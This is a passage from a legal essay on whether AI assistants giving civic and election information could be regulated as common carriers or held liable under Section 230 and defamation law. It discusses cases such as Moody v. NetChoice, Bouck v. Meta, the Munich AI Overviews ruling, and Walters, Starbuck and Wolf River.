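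This reply works well for translation and for access to the service, but much less well for the Arizona voter's question. She supplied a sentence and a purpose, and everything she relied on came from the assistant. Her dependence may justify requiring the company to let her ask, and perhaps to take care with the answer. But carriers have immunity because they carry other people's messages, and her dependence doesn't make the assistant's answer someone else's message.

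People may also never become that dependent on a few companies. Lawrence notes that several mobile networks compete in the United States despite the cost of building them. Regulators and courts also opened the old telephone monopoly to competition. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission began to let customers attach other companies' equipment to the Bell System's lines, which made room for answering machines and modems. The local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982, the year of the settlement that broke up the system, and 58 percent four years later. The lesson for assistants may be to keep the market open before anyone needs a right of access to a monopoly.

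### What carriage could make neutral

People who want "neutral" AI may mean that a developer should serve every user, treat rival businesses fairly, or keep its assistant from favouring one side in politics. Common carrier law supports some of these demands much more than others.

The common-carrier model supports equal service to users better than it supports other civic duties. A developer would have to accept questions from Democrats, Republicans and its own critics on the same terms. The rule might also help Spanish-speaking voters. Gardner found that assistants failed to answer Spanish voting questions more than twice as often as the same questions in English. A lawyer could call that unequal service, though a court would have to decide whether a carrier's duty extends to every language its customers speak. Equal service doesn't guarantee an answer, however, because a company that declined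 all election questions would still be treating everyone alike.

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal concerns the fair treatment of other businesses. Many companies build products on models they rent from a developer, which may sell a competing product. The proposal's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before cutting off direct access to some of its models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never went through.

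Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute would prohibit unjust or unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access, including discrimination in favour of the developer's own products. Its central rule comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. Developers could still sell different tiers of service and turn away foreign adversaries, fraudsters and anyone who posed a security risk. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

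Carriage principles suit this market fairly well. The Ohio judges struggled to see how to regulate a free search engine as a carrier, because courts traditionally ask whether a carrier's rates are reasonable and Google doesn't charge its users. Businesses that rent a model do pay, so a regulator would have prices and terms to compare. Congress could also write the rule itself, without asking a court to decide that a model "carries" anything.

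The proposal could help voters indirectly. A nonprofit that built a voter guide on a rented model would have some protection if the developer launched a competing guide and tried to cut off the nonprofit's access. But the proposal covers the terms on which developers sell access, not the content of answers, so the nonprofit would get the same model as everyone else, with the same mistakes about Arizona's rules.

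Common carrier law offers almost no support for requiring an assistant's answers to be politically neutral. A telephone company is neutral between political parties because it adds nothing to what its customers say. An assistant asked whether voter identification laws are worth the trouble has to write something or refuse, and it has no customers' messages to treat equally. A regulator would need a standard for a balanced answer, and the law of railroads and telephones doesn't provide one, so any duty to be even-handed needs a different justification.

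### *Moody v. NetChoice* and what it left open

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting the power of large social media platforms to remove, demote or label users' posts. Both legislatures compared the platforms to common carriers. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged the laws. One federal appeals court kept Florida's restrictions on hold, and another sided with Texas. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had worked out everything the laws covered before ruling on them as a whole.

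The majority still said that the First Amendment protects platforms such as Facebook when they choose and rank posts in their main feeds according to their own content rules. They are making expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does with an opinion page, and they keep this protection even if they accept nearly everything that users submit. A state can't override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of opinion. But it can use other tools, including competition law, so there is some room for a rule like the Vanderbilt one.

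The majority opinion didn't mention common carriers. Ray notes that Justice Samuel Alito criticised the omission and wanted the argument taken seriously, while Justice Clarence Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it. The Court therefore hasn't ruled out common-carrier status for internet companies, but Yoo had already argued that a legislature can't take away a company's speech rights by relabelling it. The Ohio judges later agreed, writing that carrier status for Google Search "would not avoid First Amendment scrutiny; it would trigger it".

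*Moody* didn't involve assistants, and its reasoning leaves at least two ways to distinguish them. The majority noted that a company may express itself in one part of its business and not in another. It also declined to consider feeds that respond only to a user's behaviour and apply none of the platform's own content standards, a limit the digital rights group EFF also points out. A state could argue that an assistant resembles such a feed because it responds to what each person types and no employee chooses the words.

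That argument is weak for the main assistants. Developers tune them to written standards that apply to all users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These standards closely resemble the community guidelines the Court relied on when it concluded that Facebook was making its own choices. The argument might work for a tool that only matches addresses to polling places. The Court has not decided the larger question of whether an assistant's answers are protected speech at all.

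The purpose of a rule matters too. Texas openly wanted to change the mix of political views on the platforms, and the majority found that purpose illegitimate. A state that wanted assistants to give the right voter registration deadline would have a different purpose, and the majority said many other interests could justify regulating these companies. *Moody* is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a rule about political balance than to one about procedural facts.

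### What carrier status would do for the Arizona voter

Suppose a legislature declared assistants to be carriers anyway, on the usual terms for companies that carry messages. The Arizona voter could complain if the developer refused her question, but she would have no claim over the missing rule about old addresses, even if the developer had known for months that it was missing.

Message carriers had one duty that resembles a duty to be accurate. Telegraph companies had to pay for garbled messages if the sender or recipient could prove negligence, according to a legal encyclopedia that Ray quotes. But the duty was to reproduce the sender's text, whether or not it was true, so a company that correctly transmitted a telegram with the wrong election date had met that duty.

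This duty of accurate transmission fits the Arizona answer poorly, even though the answer omitted a piece of official advice. The state's Clean Elections Commission never gave the assistant a message to deliver, and the voter never asked for the commission's text. Even if the assistant had copied the top entry on the commission's page word for word, she would still have left her utility bill at home.

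A ban on discriminating by content could make an assistant's answers worse. To answer voting questions well, a developer has to prefer some sources to others, such as a state election office over the AI-generated websites that misled chatbots in the Washington Post's test. The Supreme Court concluded that the Texas neutrality law would have stopped platforms from disfavouring posts because they made false claims of election fraud. A developer under a similar rule might hesitate to rank an official rebuttal above the rumour it rebuts.

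Early carriers had more liability than other businesses, and in Candeub's account governments have both raised and lowered the standard. A legislature could therefore set stricter terms for developers, requiring them to serve everyone and to take reasonable care with civic answers. That would help the Arizona voter, but only because of the duty of care, which a legislature could impose without classifying developers as carriers.

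## Does the law that protects online intermediaries cover what an assistant writes?

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content, covers an assistant's answers. If it does, developers might be able to defeat every lawsuit that relied on a duty of care, and the duty would then do little for American voters. Existing cases suggest that developers have a good defence under the statute for quotations, a poor one for invented facts and an uncertain one for summaries. A German court ruled in May 2026 that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content.

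### What Section 230 protects

Before 1996, an online service could increase its legal risk by moderating its message boards. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that such decisions gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress wanted to protect services that removed offensive material in good faith and to let the internet keep growing without much regulation.

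The central sentence of Section 230 bars treating an online service (an "interactive computer service" in the statute) as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Courts usually divide this into three requirements. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have provided the information.

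An assistant probably meets the first requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. A suit over a false answer normally treats the developer as a publisher, but a suit over a broken promise to a user may not.

Most of the disagreement is about who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps write something can therefore lose its protection even if a user wrote most of it.

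### When a service helps to create content

Nearly every website changes what its users supply, if only by formatting it, so courts needed a way to decide how much a service can contribute before it loses protection. Many ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to whatever is allegedly unlawful about the content. Improving the content in other ways doesn't count.

The leading example concerns Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. Users described the roommate they wanted in an open text box, and some wrote discriminatory things. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site's use of the box. But the site had also designed its search and email systems to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect this design because it contributed to the alleged discrimination.

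The Congressional Research Service describes two other cases that apply the test to companies handling information from other people. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result wrongly linked him to a case about indecency with a child. Google had removed spaces and changed the font, but neither change made the text defamatory, so the claim failed. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them. Other people had supplied the records, but the website lost its protection because it had paid for the illegal disclosure.

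### The arguments for and against immunity

Supporters of immunity for AI output argue that the text comes from other people. A model learns from other people's writing, an assistant with web search draws on other people's pages, and the assistant writes only in response to a user's prompt. One commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service described ChatGPT in 2023 as "entirely driven by third-party input". Two federal trial courts had already protected search engines from defamation claims over autocomplete suggestions, because the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had connected a name with certain words. A language model also predicts likely words, so a developer could argue that its output deserves the same protection.

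Writing about advertising tools, Katten lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter make the related argument that a generative model is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Courts have protected recommendation algorithms on similar grounds.

Supporters also worry that liability would deter useful products. Developers could not review every answer before a user reads it, and a developer that feared lawsuits might stop its assistant from discussing candidates or voting rules at all.

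The main argument against immunity is that the assistant's sentences are new. Developers might reply that the model only rearranges text it was trained on. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has encountered, yet people are still liable when the result is libelous.

The argument that a prompt makes the user the source of the answer is also weak for most civic questions. A user who asks an assistant to polish a false campaign flyer has supplied the falsehood. But the Arizona voter only asked about identification, so it would be strange to treat her as the source of what the assistant wrote.

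Gray and Block pointed out that immunity could also leave an injured person with no one to sue, because a libel that an assistant invents has no other author. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said that it shouldn't protect generative AI output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but neither his remarks nor theirs bind courts.

The case against immunity seems stronger for any answer that adds something false to its sources. The worry about deterrence is reasonable, but it mainly supports Congress writing a new, limited protection, since it doesn't show that another person provided the words. Without Section 230, developers would keep their other defences, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the answer was unlawful. The Arizona voter would struggle to prove that whether or not the developer had immunity.

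### Three answers about one candidate

Scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service place AI products on a spectrum from a "retrieval search engine", which Section 230 is more likely to protect, to a "creative engine". The same assistant can act as either. Suppose a voter asks about a school board candidate who has never been in trouble, and the assistant accuses her of fraud.

If the assistant quotes the accusation word for word from a local website, Section 230 probably protects the developer, because the website wrote the accusation and the candidate can sue it. *O'Kroley* supports this result, since choosing and displaying an extract is close to what a search engine does. The defence is weaker if the assistant first confirms the accusation in its own words, such as "Yes, she committed fraud".

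Summaries are a harder case because the assistant can repeat someone else's falsehood in a new sentence. Suppose one of five pages contains the false accusation and the assistant paraphrases it accurately. A court might protect the developer if it asks who made the content unlawful, but might not if it asks who wrote the sentence. The material contribution test favours the first approach, so a faithful paraphrase has a better claim to protection than one might expect from its new wording.

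The developer is in a much worse position if all five pages are accurate and the assistant introduces the error in its summary. The assistant might confuse the candidate with someone who has a similar name, or report that prosecutors charged her and leave out the acquittal. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar lawsuit, in which a man alleged that a summary on Microsoft's Bing mixed facts about him with facts about another man, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. If no page contained the accusation, it is hard to argue that anyone but the developer contributed to it.

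The case for immunity is weakest when an assistant entirely invents a criminal conviction. The developer could point only to the user's question and to the training text from which the model learned how accusations are usually worded, and neither contains the accusation.

### What American courts have decided

The most relevant American rulings are about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that led them into WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy a nearly worthless Chinese stock. The order, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), describes three Meta tools that the scammers allegedly used. One chose each advertisement's format and layout, and another mixed and matched the advertiser's own images and text. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI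 to create new text and images.

Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this on March 24, 2026, relying partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about earning 10 percent a week, and the tool added a line of its own promising "steady weekly income". Seeborg's reasoning directly answers the argument from prompts. He accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

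On the same day, Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta*, about a similar fraud, in Meta's favour. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and did not allege to the same degree that Meta had helped write them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, Seeborg considered the targeting tools "content neutral on their own". The two rulings distinguish distributing a false statement from writing one. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute protects verbatim copies of a user's or website's words but not new AI text.

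The investors in *Bouck* defeated the Section 230 defence by alleging that Meta itself made false statements, but they still lost. On June 11 Seeborg held that this allegation made it a securities case, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. The case ended without a finding on what Meta's tools had written. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the March ruling took the investors' allegations as true and doesn't bind other courts.

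Even so, *Bouck* is a bad sign for developers. Meta's tool embellished a fraudulent message that scammers had supplied. An assistant that answers a voter's question contributes more, because it writes the entire answer.

Other rulings concern AI that sorts or recommends content. Crowell & Moring's law firm survey *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that a California federal court let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In 2024, the Third Circuit appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

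None of these cases was about an assistant's answer to a user. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still described the status of generative output as "an issue of first impression", meaning courts had yet to decide it, though they have had opportunities to. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law, and won. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after months of chatbot conversations, the court let product liability claims proceed and did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

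Developers have good reason to avoid the question, because a loss would weaken their position in every later case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also appeared to distance AI companies from the statute in his 2023 Senate testimony, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. A defendant will probably need the defence eventually, and it could be xAI, which faces a proposed class action by women over sexual images of them that Grok generated. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

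### A defence that companies may have to take to trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less valuable, even for companies that the law clearly protects. *California v. Meta* is one of thousands of lawsuits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. A trial judge had refused to dismiss many of the claims, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately. Companies can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but courts make an exception for some rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from being sued at all.

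The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", so a company that loses the argument early can raise it again on appeal after the case ends. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that the statute ultimately bars, and may remove users' posts to avoid them. The objection has force, although trial judges can still dismiss a claim at the start. A company can no longer get a judge's mistake corrected before it pays for evidence-gathering and a trial.

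The ruling may also make developers wait longer for a clear answer about assistants. If a judge in the Ninth Circuit denies the defence, the developer will usually have to finish the case before it can appeal, and many defendants would settle first. If the judge accepts the defence and dismisses the whole suit, the plaintiff can appeal immediately, so the first appeals ruling on an assistant could come from a case the developer initially won.

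Congress could settle the matter. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December, and the bill died when that Congress ended. No similar exclusion appears to have become law since. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 list of the statute's exceptions covered federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking, but not AI.

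The answer affects whether states can require assistants to be accurate on civic matters. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and the Ninth Circuit reads it to bar legal duties that would make a service monitor third-party content or face liability. A state may therefore be unable to make a developer liable for errors in an assistant's summary of a county website if the summary counts as the county's information, but Section 230 is no obstacle if it counts as the developer's own content. Congress could impose a federal duty in either case.

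### The Munich ruling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, exempts intermediaries from liability for content that users supply when they transmit it, store temporary copies to speed up transmission, or host it. A host loses its exemption if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly, a condition that Section 230 doesn't have. The DSA separately requires the largest services to manage risks to elections.

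On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich decided whether these exemptions cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house and one of its companies, which sells books and magazines. In January, someone had searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a term Google's autocomplete suggested.

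The overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps, frequent name changes and customers who paid for digital content they never received, and it advised victims on what to do. A second search six days later produced an overview that added invoices for services after phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

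The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 a search still produced much the same text. Google asked for more information on February 24. By the time of the ruling the overviews had changed, and some of them warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

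#### Why the summaries were Google's own content

German law treats a search engine that only links to other people's pages as an indirect participant in any harm those pages cause, so it has to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule protected it, because the overview automatically displayed information from other websites and Google had never adopted that information as its own. It also said that the publisher's complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, and that some of the accusations resembled complaints in customer reviews.

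The court instead held Google directly responsible. The overview had its own wording and structure, starting with a "Yes" that no list of links would contain. More importantly, it included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publisher and the other company. Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. The DSA's hosting exemption did not apply because Google did more than host content.

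Earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice exempted search engines from checking pages in advance, because people couldn't use the internet without search and a search company can't investigate every site. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Users can navigate the web with ordinary links, and Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

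Concern for people who would otherwise have no remedy also influenced the court's decision. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case required some investigation could not stop anyone. Critics of Section 230 immunity describe the same gap.

#### Why "users can check" failed

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary comes from other sites, and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason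 to check it.

The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to open every link. Developers who advertise quick answers will find this argument hard to rebut. A clear warning inside the answer might have weakened the court's reasoning, but it would not have changed who wrote the false claims.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is an interim injunction, which a court grants quickly and on less evidence than a full trial requires. It forbids Google to repeat particular statements about the publisher as they appeared in the two overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages. The text had already disappeared, but this didn't help Google because it had not given a binding promise not to repeat the claims and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

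The court denied some of the publisher's requests. It refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true and the publisher had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither overview. The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because in this case the publisher had complained.

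A misled voter could not rely on this ruling directly, because it rests on German law's protection of a company's reputation. The finding that Google could compare its summaries with their sources is more useful for a civic duty. Such a check would catch invented rules, but it would catch the Arizona omission only if it covered the entire official page, not just the top entry.

It is unclear whether Google appealed. Under German procedure, a dispute over an interim injunction cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so a national precedent will have to come from another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists three related rulings. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law of reputation to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm based a similar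 duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

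## What would treating developers as publishers make them answer for?

If an assistant's answers are the developer's own content, the developer is in roughly the position of a newspaper that prints its own reporting. This could help people whom an assistant falsely accuses of crimes, but it would do much less for people who get wrong information, because American publishers generally owe their readers no duty to be accurate.

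### What a defamed person has to prove

The main legal risk in publishing a false statement is a defamation suit. Writing on Lawfare, Eugene Volokh gives a simplified definition of libel as a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of a person or corporation. The details vary by state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury. "Publishing" here means communicating the statement to someone else, so a single answer to one user can count.

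The plaintiff must also prove fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials and other public figures have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any ill will. Their evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, private individuals who can prove actual injury need only show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

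Candidates for office are normally public figures, so the people voters ask about most during an election have the hardest cases to prove.

### Disclaimers and sceptical readers

*Walters v. OpenAI* seems to be the only American case of this kind that a court has decided on the evidence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After more questions, it produced an invented summary in which Mark Walters, the radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

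In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings about errors, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than the model's training data, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. OpenAI's terms of use, which AEI quotes, also told users they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Riehl was the only person who had read the accusation, and Cason concluded that it had conveyed no defamatory meaning to him because he didn't believe it.

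Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages. The blog points out that nobody can win a suit of this kind if a general warning is enough to defeat a defamation claim. But the facts were so favourable to OpenAI that we can learn little from the ruling about cases where a reader believes what an assistant tells her.

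*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) suggests that warnings may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. A federal judge in Illinois has already refused to apply *Walters* to AI search summaries. The author James Keene sued Google over AI Overviews that stated he was serving a life sentence, in one instance for murdering three women. Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

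Google argued that a standard disclaimer accompanies every overview and that users could easily check the linked page. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both arguments for now in a September 2026 opinion, which Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length. Keene's lawyer had run searches that showed no disclaimer, so whether one had appeared was a factual dispute for later. Durkin also distinguished someone who asks a chatbot to write a summary from someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google. The second person wants facts, has had no warning signs, and will often see no reason to open the link. Durkin thought a citation makes a false statement more convincing because it suggests that someone else has already established the facts.

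According to Connor of the German broadcaster DW, the Munich court had dismissed a similar "users can check" argument in May, and Google said it would appeal the ruling. Disclaimers will therefore probably protect a developer most when a user opens a chatbot, accepts its terms and has caught it making mistakes before, and least when a summary appears above search results that the user has trusted for twenty years. Many voters see election information in such summaries.

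### What a company can know about its model

Actual malice depends on what someone knew or suspected. This test is fairly easy to apply to a newspaper, where a reporter wrote the story and an editor approved it, but at an AI company there is usually no one who wrote or approved what the assistant said.

A plaintiff could argue that developers know their models invent things, so releasing them at all is reckless or careless. Walters made this argument and lost. Cason reasoned that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, a developer would be liable for every false answer no matter how careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. Walters had not shown what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters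 offered nothing to rebut this.

This reasoning is sound, but it favors large companies. As the Technology & Marketing Law Blog notes, OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. A friend-of-the-court brief in the case, described in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, proposed a better test, which would require a plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the false statement. For an AI search summary, one such design might automatically compare the summary with the pages it cites.

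#### Volokh's answer: notice

In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh tentatively proposes another way to prove fault. A company may not know in advance what falsehoods its model will produce about someone, but if that person reports a specific one and the company refuses to act, its conduct may meet the actual-malice standard. Developers would then need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely modelled on how websites remove material after a copyright complaint.

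Volokh compares the company to a reporter whose subject denies having pleaded guilty to a crime. A reporter who ignores the denial and publishes shows reckless disregard for the truth. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. The Volokh Conspiracy also uses this example. The relevant knowledge belongs to the company's people, so it doesn't matter whether a language model can "know" anything.

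#### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google tests this theory. Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024 that Google's Bard chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. An employee who had tried to help told him that she had failed and had resigned. His lawyers then sent notices that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated after those notices, between August 14 and October 17. They included accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction, and participation in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google did not contend that any of them were true.

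Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, alleged facts showing actual malice, or described the kind of damages Tennessee law requires. On July 24, 2026, Adams rejected all three arguments.

To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, and that the AI had "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not reasonably accuse the AI of habitually making false statements and then rely on its admission. On damages, Adams found that Starbuck's account of his fears for his family's safety was enough, because Tennessee allows compensation for emotional distress.

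Adams gave weight to the notices when she considered actual malice. She wrote that they might have listed the same false statements, reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and led to no correction, but she had not seen them. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google had the required knowledge, and a letter to a company's lawyers may never have reached its engineers.

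Adams was applying an unusually low standard. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, whereas federal courts require something closer to plausibility. So she refused to disregard another of the AI's supposed confessions, that Google had engineered it to harm people its executives disliked. A chatbot's account of its own design is very poor evidence, and this allegation is unlikely to hold up once real evidence is available. The notices are a much stronger basis for the case.

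The ruling also leaves open the most basic question, whether defamation claims over AI output are viable. Google assumed for this motion only that such output "can be defamatory", and it can still dispute the point later. Adams expressly took no position.

#### The limits of notice and blocking

A newspaper can delete a false sentence from its website, but a model may write the same accusation again in different words, so a single correction may not be enough. Keene complained to Google three times in 2025, and Google allegedly apologised each time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he now alleges that on June 15, 2026, an overview repeated one of the original falsehoods, that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Later overviews allegedly called him a gun dealer and a drug kingpin.

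The bluntest solution is to stop the assistant from discussing the person at all. In 2023, Brian Hood, then the mayor of an Australian shire, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Users later found that ChatGPT broke off any answer that contained his name. Such a filter protects a mayor's reputation but stops residents from using the assistant to learn about their mayor. Candidates could also try to get accurate information about themselves blocked by filing false complaints, so a sensible system would investigate complaints before blocking anything.

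### When a private business loses money

Private people and businesses avoid much of this difficulty because they may need to prove only negligence. The most promising of their claims is *Wolf River Electric v. Google*. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the state attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No government body had ever sued it. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview cited several sources for that statement, none of which contained it.

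Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to specific losses. It alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the information was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Those totals deserve some scepticism until a court has examined them, but even one cancelled contract would be more than Walters had.

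The case has made little progress since Wolf River filed it in March 2025. Google tried to move it to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google is liable.

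If the case does produce one, the court may have to decide what reasonable care means for a system that writes millions of answers. The Volokh Conspiracy calls negligence liability "a hard call". A newspaper can take extra care with private individuals and write more freely about politicians, but a model may not reliably tell the two apart. A developer worried about negligence suits might therefore make its assistant vaguer about everyone, including officials voters have good reason to ask about.

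American courts have seen few of these cases. In June 2026, Volokh reported two suits that Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts as the eighth and ninth. Both allege that AI summaries overstated accusations found in real documents, a common complaint against newspapers. Future suits may resemble these more than the ones over wholly invented crimes, because newer assistants search the web and more of their errors will presumably be bad summaries of real pages.

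### Why misinformed readers are different

All these plaintiffs sued over false claims about themselves, as the voting-machine company Dominion did when it sued Fox News over claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 election. Fox settled in 2023, paying Dominion about $787 million for the damage to its reputation. Viewers who had believed the claims received nothing.

Readers have occasionally sued publishers over errors in what they published. The best-known American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and relied on it when gathering wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, on several theories, including product liability, negligence and negligent misrepresentation.

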